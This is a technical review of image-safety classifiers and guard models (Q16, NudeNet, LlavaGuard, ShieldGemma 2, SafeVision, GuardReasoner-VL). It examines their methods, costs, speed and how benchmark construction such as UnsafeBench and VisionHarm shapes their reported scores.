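
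An operator can make the filter stricter by raising one number in the code, which in effect lowers all the thresholds together. But filtering violence or hate would require adding new concepts, each with its own threshold.

### Q16: two trained prompts

Q16 is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built Q16 to help people answer that question for collections too large to look through (*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, 2022).

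They began with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and the same with "negative", and compared each picture's embedding with both. Handwritten sentences like these worked only moderately well, so the researchers turned to prompt learning. They left CLIP unchanged and adjusted the numbers in the two text embeddings until each picture in the training set was closer to the correct one. The results, t₋ and t₊, no longer correspond to any sentence that a person could write. The probability that a picture is negative is:

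p(negative | x) = e^cos(z, t₋) / (e^cos(z, t₋) + e^cos(z, t₊)) = sigmoid(cos(z, t₋) − cos(z, t₊))

The right-hand side is equivalent to a linear probe if the embeddings are scaled to length 1. The difference of the two cosines then equals z·(t₋ − t₊), so t₋ − t₊ serves as w, and there is no constant b. Prompt learning differs mainly in its starting point. A probe starts from arbitrary weights, while the prompts start from sentences that already mean roughly the right thing, which probably helps when examples are scarce. Q16's accuracy exceeded 90% with 60 training images. With about 1,500 it reached 96.3%, compared with 78% to 85% for convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet's object pictures instead of CLIP's captioned images.

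Those figures overstate Q16's performance, because the test contained only clear cases. The training collection has 2,941 photographs with moral ratings from 2,716 people. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 with low ratings and the 712 with high ones, and left out the 1,267 in between. Q16 has no "neither" option, so it must assign even a photograph of a stapler to one of the two groups, and the 96.3% doesn't measure how well it handles such images.

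In the painting example, the change of style shrank every cosine by the same factor. That would shrink the difference between Q16's two cosines but not change which was larger, so Q16 would keep the same label. Real changes of style don't affect every cosine equally, but because Q16 compares two prompts instead of using a fixed threshold, it should still be less sensitive to them than the Stable Diffusion filter.

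Q16's mistakes are more likely to come from what it learned to associate with immorality. When Schramowski and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, it selected 40,501 of 1.33 million pictures. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and it also selected hundreds of ticks and spiders. It found swastikas, people in Ku Klux Klan robes and a bathtub stained with blood, some of which earlier manual searches had missed. This is a good result for a list that a person will check, which is how the researchers intended Q16 to be used. They advised against removing images based on its output alone, but many later papers treat that output as final.

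### Flagging an image if either detector does

Q16's training photographs contain almost no explicit nudity, so *Safe Latent Diffusion* added NudeNet and counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. This rule became common practice. Qu and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.665 on the UnsafeBench categories that the two classifiers cover, and concluded that it needed improvement.

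An either-or rule can only add flags. Every unsafe picture that Q16 or NudeNet catches alone stays caught, and every harmless picture that one of them flags by mistake stays flagged. Recall therefore can't fall below the better of the two recalls, and the false-positive rate can't fall below the worse of the two false-positive rates. If the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are:

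recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Suppose one classifier catches 70% of unsafe pictures and flags 10% of safe ones, and another catches 60% and flags 5%. If their errors are independent, combining them so that either can flag a picture catches 88% of unsafe pictures and flags 14.5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 pictures, 100 of them unsafe, that gives 88 correct flags and about 130 wrong ones. Precision is 40%, lower than for either classifier alone (44% and 57%), and F1 is 0.55, between their individual scores of 0.54 and 0.59. Requiring both to agree would produce fewer false alarms and more misses.

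Using Q16 and NudeNet together mainly widens coverage, because they mostly detect different things. Detecting a stabbing still depends on Q16 and detecting nudity on NudeNet, but either classifier can wrongly flag a harmless picture. A team that cares about only one of these subjects does better with just the classifier for it.

The rule also hides differences between papers. *SHIFT* (2026), on steering image generators away from chosen concepts, counts a picture as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet's newer detector finds any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and the belly. A picture of a barefoot child on a beach would therefore count. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) likewise flags a picture when either Q16 or NudeNet does. Readers can't compare the percentages of "inappropriate" images in different papers without knowing which version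 of NudeNet, which body parts and which threshold each one used.

### Why people still use them

One reason to use a small classifier is that it takes less money and time. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V to classify 1,000 images. At that rate, classifying the 7.94 million images that Friedrich and colleagues screened would have cost about $159,000 and taken nine months if done one after another. GPT-4V is an old model and prices have changed, but a linear probe needs only 768 multiplications per image once the embedding has been computed.

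Most of the computation goes into the embedding. The CLIP-based classifiers in the audit by Leu and colleagues take up about 888 megabytes, of which LAION's three layers account for less than one megabyte. Teams that clean training data often compute CLIP embeddings anyway, so running the detector adds very little computation. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation describes this arrangement in the company's data-cleaning toolkit, which still uses LAION's detector from 2022.

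These models also run on the user's own machine, which helps keep private photographs private. NudeNet's demonstration, for example, runs in the browser and sends no pictures to a server. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it, so a team can repeat an earlier measurement exactly.

Researchers value that stability when they compare methods for making image generators safer. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) used NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6 to count exposed body parts in images generated from a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts. NudeNet detected 646 in the original generator's images, between 18 and 23 with recent safety methods, and 15 with the new method. The drop from 646 is convincing, but the difference between 18 and 15 could come from detector errors. With one image per prompt, a detector that wrongly found a body part in 0.3% of harmless images would report about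 14 in a perfectly safe set. The count also leaves out any nudity NudeNet can't recognise.

Researchers still use MultiHeaded to check results from another classifier. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that generators built on multimodal language models produced more unsafe images than diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. The researchers scored the images mainly with OpenAI's moderation service, and the result held when they rescored them with MultiHeaded.

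Some researchers also use these classifiers as training rewards. Han and Lee trained a control model that requires a safety score several times per picture. Running NudeNet and calling OpenAI's service each time was too slow, so they trained a still smaller network to predict the combined score from the generator's unfinished data, and used the two original classifiers only for the final picture. The smaller network learned from their scores rather than from human labels, so it has probably copied their errors and added some of its own.

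Small classifiers are also useful for screening images before slower ones run. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 49,874 images and videos from the forum 4chan to study fake nude pictures of real people. A small open classifier from Falconsai first discarded the images that weren't sexual. The rest went to a commercial detector of AI-generated images and, if that found nothing, to a classifier for digitally undressed photographs. An image that the first screen discards by mistake never reaches the other two, so the sequence can't have a higher recall than the first screen.

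## General multimodal models and the guard models built from them

A small dedicated classifier detects only what its developers labelled. If a company decides to ban pictures of weapons, it needs another classifier or a new set of labelled examples. A VLM already recognises weapons, along with most other things people photograph, so the company can add the rule to the prompt. But a large VLM is slow and expensive, and its judgements may reflect its training rather than the written rule. Developers build guard models to address these problems, with mixed success.

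### Prompting a general model

To use a VLM as a classifier, a developer must write a prompt containing the policy and choose a rule for turning the model's answer into a label. Qu and colleagues found that both affect the score when they tested GPT-4V on UnsafeBench. Changing only the wording of the prompt raised F1 from 0.61 with the bare question to 0.68 with definitions added, and to 0.71 when the prompt also told the model to forget its own definition.

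They used a majority vote of the three answers as the final label. The vote scored 0.709, no better than the third prompt alone. Voting reduces the risk of choosing a poor prompt, but a developer could instead find the best one by testing all three on a few hundred labelled images. Each image would then need only one answer.

This test was easier than real use in one respect. The prompt defined only the category under which the researchers had collected the image, so GPT-4V checked a picture from the hate category against the definition of hate alone. Developers of a product don't know in advance which rule an upload might break, so they have to put the whole policy into one prompt or ask about each category separately. Separate questions make a false alarm more likely. With 11 categories, a false-positive rate of 5% on each and independent errors, the product would flag 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%,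 of harmless images.

Results also depend on how the model's answers are scored, especially when it refuses to answer. Qu and colleagues counted a refusal as "unsafe" because they took it to mean that the image had triggered the model's safeguards. They assigned a random label to the answers that gave no clear verdict, about 0.1% of the total. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) also counted refusals as unsafe when they compared GPT-4o with their own guard model on requests that combined an image and text. GPT-4o flagged 48.5% of the harmless requests and the guard model 5.2%, but some of GPT-4o's false alarms were probably refusals. Counting refusals separately is useful because a different prompt might remove them, while a wrong judgement is harder to fix.

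GPT-4V's two cents and three seconds per image would roughly triple with all three prompts. For a current model, a buyer can estimate the cost with this formula:

cost per image = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A token is a word or part of a word, and the model converts each image into tokens too. Suppose the policy takes 1,500 tokens and the image 1,000, and a provider charges an invented price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A one-word answer then costs about $2.50 per 1,000 images. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to $12.50. Many current general models reason before they answer unless the developer turns that off.

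Speed varies just as much. Xu and colleagues measured 5.0 seconds per image for GPT-4o, 1.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.4 for the open model Qwen2-VL-72B. Newer models have replaced all three, so buyers should check the speed and price of a current model on a sample of their own images.

### Reading a score from a token

A model's answer of "safe" or "unsafe" gives developers no threshold to adjust. But before generating each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so developers can use the probability of "Yes" or "unsafe" as a score.

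Google's ShieldGemma 2 works this way. Its prompt contains an image and one rule, asks whether the image violates the rule, and requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". *ShieldGemma 2* gives a formula for the score that is equivalent to:

score = (p(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (p(Yes)^(1/T) + p(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

Here p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities of the two tokens, and T and α are settings that the developer chooses. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, "No" has 0.3, and other tokens share the rest. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.59, while keeping T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 lowers it to 0.64. Raising either setting pulls scores towards 0.5, which helps if the model is overconfident. When α is 0, changing T doesn't change how the scores rank the images, so it can't improve the trade-off between precision and recall, although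 it changes which threshold gives a particular trade-off.

On Google's own benchmark, choosing the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2's token-probability score, instead of taking its "Yes" or "No" answer, improved F1 by only 0.8%. The score is more useful to a buyer who considers false positives much worse than false negatives, or the reverse, because F1 weights them equally. Token probabilities are always available from an open model, but some commercial services don't return them.

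### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most guard models start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to make the correct answers to a set of examples more probable. The training set can be small. Helff and colleagues used 4,571 examples for LlavaGuard, and each training run took less than four hours on five graphics processors (GPUs). Labelling the images probably took more work than the training.

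Changing billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, reduces this by leaving the original parameters alone and learning a small correction. A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. If W is one of these, LoRA replaces it with:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W, but together they contain far fewer adjustable numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. B starts as all zeros, so training begins with the original model's behaviour. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, so the finished model is no slower than the original. The developer can instead keep several corrections, perhaps one per policy, and swap them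 on the same base model.

Xu and colleagues trained SafeVision with LoRA, and Qu and colleagues used it to train PerspectiveVision. LoRA limits how the model can change, but the model can still overfit to the training labels.

### Four families of guard model

Besides LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, the best-known guard models include Meta's Llama Guard series and GuardReasoner-VL, which Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained to reason before giving a verdict.

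| Guard model | Parameters | Built from | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.5 or 7 billion | Llava-OneVision | Image and full policy | Rating, category, explanation |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | Gemma 3 | Image and one rule | "Yes" or "No", with a score |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion | Llama 3.2-Vision | Policy and a conversation with one image | Safe or unsafe, with category codes |
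| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Llama 4 Scout | Policy and a conversation with one or more images | Safe or unsafe, with category codes |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 3 or 7 billion | Qwen2.5-VL | Text, an image or both, and any reply from an assistant | Reasoning, then a verdict on the request and the reply |

Helff and colleagues wanted LlavaGuard to follow changes in the policy, so they added altered copies of some training examples. In some copies, they took an image that people had rated unsafe, rewrote the prompt to allow the category it violated, and changed the correct answer to safe. In others, they allowed up to three unrelated categories and left the answer as unsafe. A model that ignored the policy text would get many of these examples wrong. People supplied the ratings and categories, but a VLM wrote the explanations after seeing the correct rating. LlavaGuard writes its rating before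 its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the rating, and a developer who needs only the rating can stop the model there. The smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100 GPU, so one such GPU could screen the 7.94 million images from Friedrich and colleagues' experiment in about a week.

For ShieldGemma 2, Google's team had the general model Gemini 2 Flash label the training images, using the written rules and a few examples. This made it easy to start on a new policy, but ShieldGemma 2 will have learned Gemini's mistakes too. The team also generated images meant to be borderline, from prompts that an earlier, text-only ShieldGemma had misjudged. Adding them raised F1 from 91.3% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% for violence, but made no difference for sexual content. Each prompt contains one rule, so a product with three rules must run the model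 three times per image, although it can process the image once and reuse the result.

Chi and colleagues built Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations between a person and an AI assistant about an image. Its 13 categories describe responses that, for example, "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crime. A photograph of a stabbing with no text beside it doesn't clearly do any of these. In the developers' own test, the model's F1 on the assistant's replies was 0.94. When given only images, it almost never flags anything. Helff and colleagues measured its recall at 0.56%, and Liu and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.0048.

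Results were less uniform when Xu and colleagues put their own definitions of unsafe images in the prompt. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 92% of sexual images in one of their test sets but none of the images of crime, self-harm, animal cruelty or disasters. The default policy therefore doesn't fully explain its failure on images. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on text and images together, so these results may not apply to it. Anyone considering either model to screen uploads should first test it on images without text.

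### How SafeVision learned its policy

Xu and colleagues describe SafeVision's training in more detail than most developers do. They built versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters from the open model InternVL2.5. They first changed how the model splits text so that each category name became a single token, which made answers 18% faster and raised accuracy by 1.3%.

They worried mainly that training a model on one kind of question would make it lose other abilities, including reading a policy, so they wrote six question-answer pairs for every training image. In the first four, the model must name the category without being given a policy, choose from ten categories, say only whether the image is unsafe, and explain why the image belongs to its category. In the fifth, it receives the full policy and must give a verdict with an explanation. In the sixth, the policy omits the correct category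 and the model must decline to assign one, which teaches it to follow the prompt even when it recognises the image from earlier training.

In a trial with 2,000 training images, accuracy was 62.7% with the full-policy question alone and 80.4% with all six questions. The researchers attribute the gain to variety, but using six questions per image also gives the model six times as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain.

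Next, the researchers cleaned the data and revised the policy in repeated rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned SafeVision with LoRA, ran it on a validation set, and gave its mistakes to GPT-4o. If a mistake involved something the policy didn't define, GPT-4o rewrote the policy. Then SafeVision and three other VLMs voted on whether each image fitted the revised definition of its category, and the researchers dropped images with too little support. In round e, SafeVision's vote had a weight of w√e, and each of the others had (1 − w√e)/3. If w were 0.25, SafeVision would have a quarter of the vote in the first round and half in the fourth.

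After three rounds on part of the data, accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 75.2% when the researchers updated only the model and 56.0% when they updated only the policy. However, letting the model increasingly determine its own training data carries a risk, because an image that it consistently misclassifies becomes more likely to be removed, even if the label was correct. The remaining data is then easier for that model, and if the test images are cleaned the same way, the score rises without any improvement in the classifier.

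The third step changed what counted most in training. Normally every token of the correct answer counts equally, so a long explanation can outweigh the verdict. Xu and colleagues used a weighted average instead:

loss = Σ MₜLₜ / Σ Mₜ

Lₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token at position t, and Mₜ is that token's weight. If two tokens in a 30-token answer state the verdict, they make up 7% of the total weight when all tokens are weighted equally. Giving each verdict token a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1 raises the verdict's share to 42%. Larger weights improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, because the rest of the answer had too little influence on training.

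They then collected SafeVision's remaining mistakes on the validation set and paired each wrong answer with the correct one. They trained SafeVision on these pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one.

Users can add a new category without further training by putting a definition and a few examples in the prompt. The examples are written descriptions of images with the right verdicts, so nobody has to collect harmful pictures. The larger model did best with four examples and got worse with too many. The smaller model kept reverting to its original categories, so the larger one is the better choice for a buyer who expects to add categories.

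SafeVision's full training procedure seems to matter more than its training images. On the developers' own test set, the 2-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 scored 36.9% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on VisionHarm, the image collection the developers built for SafeVision, raised the score to 63.1%, and the full procedure raised it to 91.8%. The full procedure reached 73.4% even with LlavaGuard's much smaller training set.

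Xu and colleagues report that the larger SafeVision takes 0.065 seconds per image when prompted only for the image's category. That prompt contains no policy, so in this mode SafeVision is a classifier with fixed categories. It takes 0.313 seconds with a written policy and a short explanation, and 0.766 seconds with four examples in the prompt. The slower figures are therefore the relevant ones for anyone who wants to write their own rules.

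SafeVision's developers say it is 16 times faster than GPT-4o, based on a time of 0.313 seconds. Without any of their speed improvements, it would take 1.753 seconds. Most of the saving comes from a toolkit for running models efficiently and a limit on answer length, and users of other open models could apply similar measures.

### Whether reasoning improves the verdict

SafeVision's standard answers, like LlavaGuard's, give the verdict first. GuardReasoner-VL writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can affect the result. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write about five steps of reasoning for each of 123,000 training examples, then fine-tuned GuardReasoner-VL to imitate that reasoning.

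They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those with a high reward. For this stage they chose examples that the model had got wrong four times out of four. They also joined pairs of examples into one and labelled the result harmful if either part was, to teach the model to find harmful material among harmless material. The reward was:

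r = (s − 1) / min(l, β)²

Here, s is 1 if the verdicts on the request and the reply are both right, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is. l is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. A fully correct answer gets 0, the highest possible reward, whatever its length. An answer with one wrong verdict gets −12.5 at a length of 0.2 but only −3.1 at 0.4, if the cap allows that length. The model therefore learns to reason for longer on examples it gets wrong. The researchers also made an "Eco" version that writes less.

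Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested whether the reasoning is worth the wait. His guard, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and writes nothing at all. It turns the request, the reply and the image into one embedding, compares this with two reference points for safe content and four for harmful content, and outputs a probability. Na trained it with LoRA on the same 123,000 examples, minus the reasoning. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

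| Test material | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL 3B | GuardReasoner-VL 3B Eco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text requests | 77.8 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Replies to text requests | 79.7 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Requests with an image and text | 82.4 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Replies to requests with an image | 71.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Images alone (HarmImg) | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |

The guards are about equal on text. The reasoning model leads by four points on requests that include an image, and by more than five on images alone (70.93 against 65.52). The HarmImg row matters most for screening uploads, but it is an in-distribution test for all three models. Liu and colleagues made it by setting aside a fifth of the images they had collected for training, including some from UnsafeBench. The test was not in-distribution for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which scored 0.48 on the same images.

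Na suspects that the gap comes from how well the models process images, not from the missing reasoning. When GuardReasoner-VL gives its verdict, only about 6% of its attention (the weight it places on each part of the input) falls on the image, compared with 47% if it were spread evenly. When Na had the model rewrite its reasoning for the same input, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct.

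The Eco results, however, suggest that longer reasoning does help with images. Eco belongs to the same family as the full model but writes less. It scores almost the same on text and four points lower on images alone, and in the 7-billion-parameter versions the difference on images is six points. This is a closer comparison than the one with ResponseGuard, which uses a different base model. But the base model matters too. When Na applied his method to another base model of about the same size, the HarmImg score fell from 65.5 to 60.2, a drop as large as the gap he was trying to explain. Separating the two effects would require training the same base model with and without reasoning.

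The difference in speed is much clearer. GuardReasoner-VL took a median of 10.12 seconds per verdict on an RTX A6000 GPU, and ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times less. An image adds 88 milliseconds to ResponseGuard's time, for a total of roughly 0.16 seconds, which is still about 65 times less. If each GPU handled one image at a time, a site with a million uploads a day would need two such GPUs for ResponseGuard and about 117 for GuardReasoner-VL. Batching images would reduce both numbers.

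Reasoning also makes the token score less useful. By the time GuardReasoner-VL gives its verdict, its reasoning has usually settled the answer, and Na found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. A threshold can't separate images that have the same score. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. For a product that must rarely block harmless pictures, this could matter more than five points of F1.

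### Choosing between a general model and a guard

Fine-tuning clearly improves small open models. On Helff and colleagues' test set, the larger LlavaGuard had a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 60.8% for its base model. On HarmImg, the guard built from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 70.9, and the base model scored 48.7. Both tests resemble the guards' training data, but ShieldGemma 2 also improved on its base model, Gemma 3, on UnsafeBench images that Google's team had relabelled. Its F1 for sexual content was 64.2%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. A company that has already decided to run a small model on its own machines should choose a fine-tuned one.

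It is less certain that a small guard beats a large general model. GPT-4o scored 72.9% on LlavaGuard's test set, far below LlavaGuard, but the same team had labelled both LlavaGuard's training images and the test images under the same policy. When Xu and colleagues tested models on UnsafeBench, a dataset built by others, SafeVision chose the right category for 71.4% of images, GPT-4o for 70.3%, and an older and larger version of LlavaGuard for 61.6%. LlavaGuard therefore lost its lead over GPT-4o on this dataset, and SafeVision's lead was about one point, compared with nine on its main test set.

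SafeVision was further ahead on the simpler question of whether an image was unsafe at all, with an F1 of 0.73 against GPT-4o's 0.61. GPT-4o missed more unsafe images but flagged only 7% of the safe ones, compared with SafeVision's 16%. GPT-4o might have been the better choice for a product where false alarms are a serious problem.

General models aren't always so cautious about flagging images. On Google's own violence benchmark, GPT-4o mini caught every violating image, but only 40% of the images it flagged broke the rule. Google chose the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 but not for GPT-4o mini, which explains some of the difference between their results. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o mini also had a smaller area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold.

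All the general models in these comparisons date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the results are weak evidence against using a general model today. Cost, speed and control are better reasons to prefer a guard model. An open guard model offers the same privacy and stability as a downloaded dedicated classifier. A general model makes more sense when there are only a few thousand images a day to check, when the policy changes every month, or when the harm in a post depends on its caption.

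Companies can also use both kinds of model. Na recommends a fast guard for every item and a slower reasoning model for those the guard is unsure about. In his tests the guard was less confident about images than about text, so image screening would send more cases to the slower model. A general model can also label a company's images under the company's policy to provide training data for a small guard, as Gemini did for ShieldGemma 2. People should still label the test images, because if the general model labels those too, any mistake the guard copied from it will count as a correct answer.

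## How benchmarks are assembled and what their scores say

Many of the scores in the last two sections come from UnsafeBench. Every score measured on it depends partly on where its creators looked for images and which ones they kept. The same is true of scores on the test sets that developers build for their own models.

### From 158 keywords to 10,146 images

Unsafe images are rare on the web, so a random sample would contain too few to test a classifier. Qu and colleagues instead searched for them by keyword. They split the definitions of their 11 categories into search terms and used Vicuna-33b, an open language model, to add ten examples per category, such as knife attacks for Violence and the flat earth theory for Deception. This gave them 158 keywords, 12 to 16 per category.

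The researchers searched two collections, LAION-5B and Lexica, with these keywords and took the most relevant results. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages. Lexica is a gallery of pictures made with image generators, mostly Stable Diffusion. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images, or about 80 per keyword, with 5,815 from LAION-5B and 7,117 from Lexica.

Three authors labelled the images themselves, partly because recognising hate symbols takes expertise and partly to spare other people from seeing the images. They marked 6,098 images as safe, 4,048 as unsafe and 2,786 as not applicable. In a second pass, they assigned each unsafe image to a category. The benchmark excludes the "not applicable" images, leaving 10,146, of which 40% are unsafe.

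UnsafeBench leaves out pictures that are too blurry to judge, which a live classifier can't do. It also contains no child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess, so a high score on it is no evidence that a classifier can detect such material.

### Scores by category

The average F1 of the classifiers that cover each category was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but about 0.35 for hateful ones, where the best classifier, Q16, scored 0.533. Qu and colleagues concluded that detecting hateful images needs more work.

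But a category's F1 also depends on how many of its images are unsafe, which varies a great deal here. Safe images have no category of their own, so they count under the one whose keywords found them. Searches for sexual content mostly found sexual content, while five in six images in the hate category are safe. A classifier that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the unsafe share, p, so its score is:

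F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives a baseline for each category:

| Category | Images | Unsafe share | F1 if every image is flagged | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1,054 | 65% | 0.79 | not covered | 0.85 |
| Political | 831 | 59% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Illegal Activity | 859 | 52% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Shocking | 1,151 | 52% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 960 | 42% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
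| Spam | 796 | 40% | 0.57 | not covered | 0.54 |
| Health | 769 | 36% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Deception | 809 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Harassment | 933 | 22% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Self-Harm | 994 | 19% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Hate | 990 | 16% | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| All | 10,146 | 40% | 0.57 | not covered | 0.71 |

Seven classifiers cover the sexual category, and only GPT-4V beat the F1 of 0.786 that comes from flagging every image. The four dedicated classifiers scored between 0.624 (NudeNet) and 0.785 (the Stable Diffusion filter). They may still be useful, because F1 doesn't count the safe images that a classifier correctly passes. But an F1 near 0.8 in this category is weak evidence that a classifier can tell sexual images from others.

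In Google's own benchmark, 67% of the images for the dangerous-content policy are unsafe. *ShieldGemma 2* reports that LlavaGuard, running under its original policy, had a precision of 67.0%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 80.3% on these images. A model that flagged every image would get almost exactly the same scores.

### Why the hate scores are so low

GPT-4V has a lower F1 on hate than Q16, although it missed fewer than half as many hateful images. The explanation is in the false-positive rates, 42.5% for GPT-4V and 16.6% for Q16, and in the 830 safe images they apply to. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

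| | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images flagged, of 160 | 111 | 137 |
| Unsafe images missed | 49 | 23 |
| Safe images flagged, of 830 | 138 | 353 |
| Precision | 45% | 28% |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The results are close to the published F1 scores of 0.533 and 0.423. GPT-4V caught 26 more hateful images than Q16 but also flagged 215 more safe images.

The same two sets of error rates would produce quite different F1 scores in the sexual category, which has 683 unsafe images and 371 safe ones. Q16 would score 0.78 and GPT-4V 0.82. Much of the apparent gap between hate and sexual content could therefore come from the different ratios of unsafe to safe images.

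Hateful images still seem difficult to classify. A false-positive rate of 42.5% is poor whatever the mix of safe and unsafe images, even if some of those flags were refusals to answer. Qu and colleagues say both classifiers missed 58 hateful images, but by the published rates GPT-4V missed only about 23 in this category. Some of the 58 may belong to other categories, or one of the figures may be wrong.

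### VisionHarm-T and VisionHarm-C

Xu and colleagues built two test sets alongside their guard model SafeVision. VisionHarm-T comes from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. To find candidates, the team fine-tuned SigLIP, an image encoder similar to CLIP, on unsafe images they had collected by hand. They then gave four VLMs each candidate along with the definition of its category, and kept the image only if all four classified it as belonging to that category.

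This rule removes many wrong labels, but it also removes difficult images. Suppose half of the candidates are easy, and any model judges them correctly 95% of the time, while the other half are hard, and the rate is 60%. If the four models make mistakes independently, the rule keeps 81% of the easy images and 13% of the hard ones. A classifier with the same two accuracy rates would score 77.5% on all the candidates and 90.2% on the images kept. Real models often make the same mistakes, which would weaken the effect but also let some wrong labels through.

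In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three models describe each image for another benchmark. They settled disagreements by majority vote instead of discarding the image.

One of the four VLMs was InternVL2.5-8B, the base model for the larger SafeVision, so the base model had already confirmed the labels on these images before any training. This may have helped SafeVision less than it seems, because confirming a suggested category is apparently much easier than picking one. InternVL2.5-26B, also one of the four, scored only 53.4% on VisionHarm-T when it had to choose between all the categories.

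The team made VisionHarm-C because VisionHarm-T drew on too few sources. The new dataset has 2,863 images, reviewed and labelled by hand, and more than 300 have several labels. Only 650 of the images are real. The other 2,213 came from image generators such as Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Some of the prompts came from earlier research on unsafe generation, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The 15 categories include ID cards, alcohol and five or six kinds of sexual or suggestive image, but there is no category for hate.

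Xu and colleagues report accuracy, here the share of images for which a model chose the right category, so these figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores above:

| Test set | SafeVision | GPT-4o | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T | 92.0% | 83.4% | 8.6 |
| VisionHarm-C | 91.3% | 75.8% | 15.5 |
| LlavaGuard's test set | 79.5% | 65.8% | 13.7 |
| UnsafeBench | 71.4% | 70.3% | 1.1 |

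SafeVision's accuracy is about 20 points lower on UnsafeBench than on its developers' own test sets, VisionHarm-T and VisionHarm-C. Some of that gap exists because UnsafeBench is harder. GPT-4o's accuracy is also lower there, by 13.1 points compared with VisionHarm-T and 5.5 points compared with VisionHarm-C. Subtracting GPT-4o's losses from SafeVision's leaves roughly 7 to 14 points that SafeVision gains from being tested on its developers' own data.

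The same subtraction gives a much better result for ShieldGemma 2. Its F1 for sexual content fell 24.4 points, from 88.6% on Google's own benchmark to 64.2% on the UnsafeBench images that Google's team relabelled. GPT-4o mini fell 23.2 points, from 80.3% to 57.1%, so the test images or their mix probably account for most of ShieldGemma 2's drop.

SafeVision also has a large lead on LlavaGuard's test set, which another team built. SafeVision's categories closely resemble LlavaGuard's, so familiar categories may help as much as familiar images. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on three image benchmarks, and LlavaGuard came first only on its own benchmark, with an F1 of 81.4%.

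### Near misses and ordinary pictures

The safe images in UnsafeBench are the harmless results of searches for harmful things. A search for "Celtic cross", one of the examples of hate symbols, presumably returns gravestones and jewellery as well as white-power tattoos. These near misses are useful for comparing classifiers, because nearly any classifier can recognise a photograph of a sofa as safe, but they are a poor guide to how many pictures a product will block by mistake.

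Classifiers flag far fewer images in tests on ordinary pictures. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) describes a small safety module that reads the internal signals of a larger model. On three collections of everyday images with questions or instructions, its versions flagged an average of 0.11% to 0.60% of requests. SafeVision flagged 16% of UnsafeBench's safe images, and GPT-4o flagged 7%. The comparison is rough because the models and their inputs differ, but the models alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

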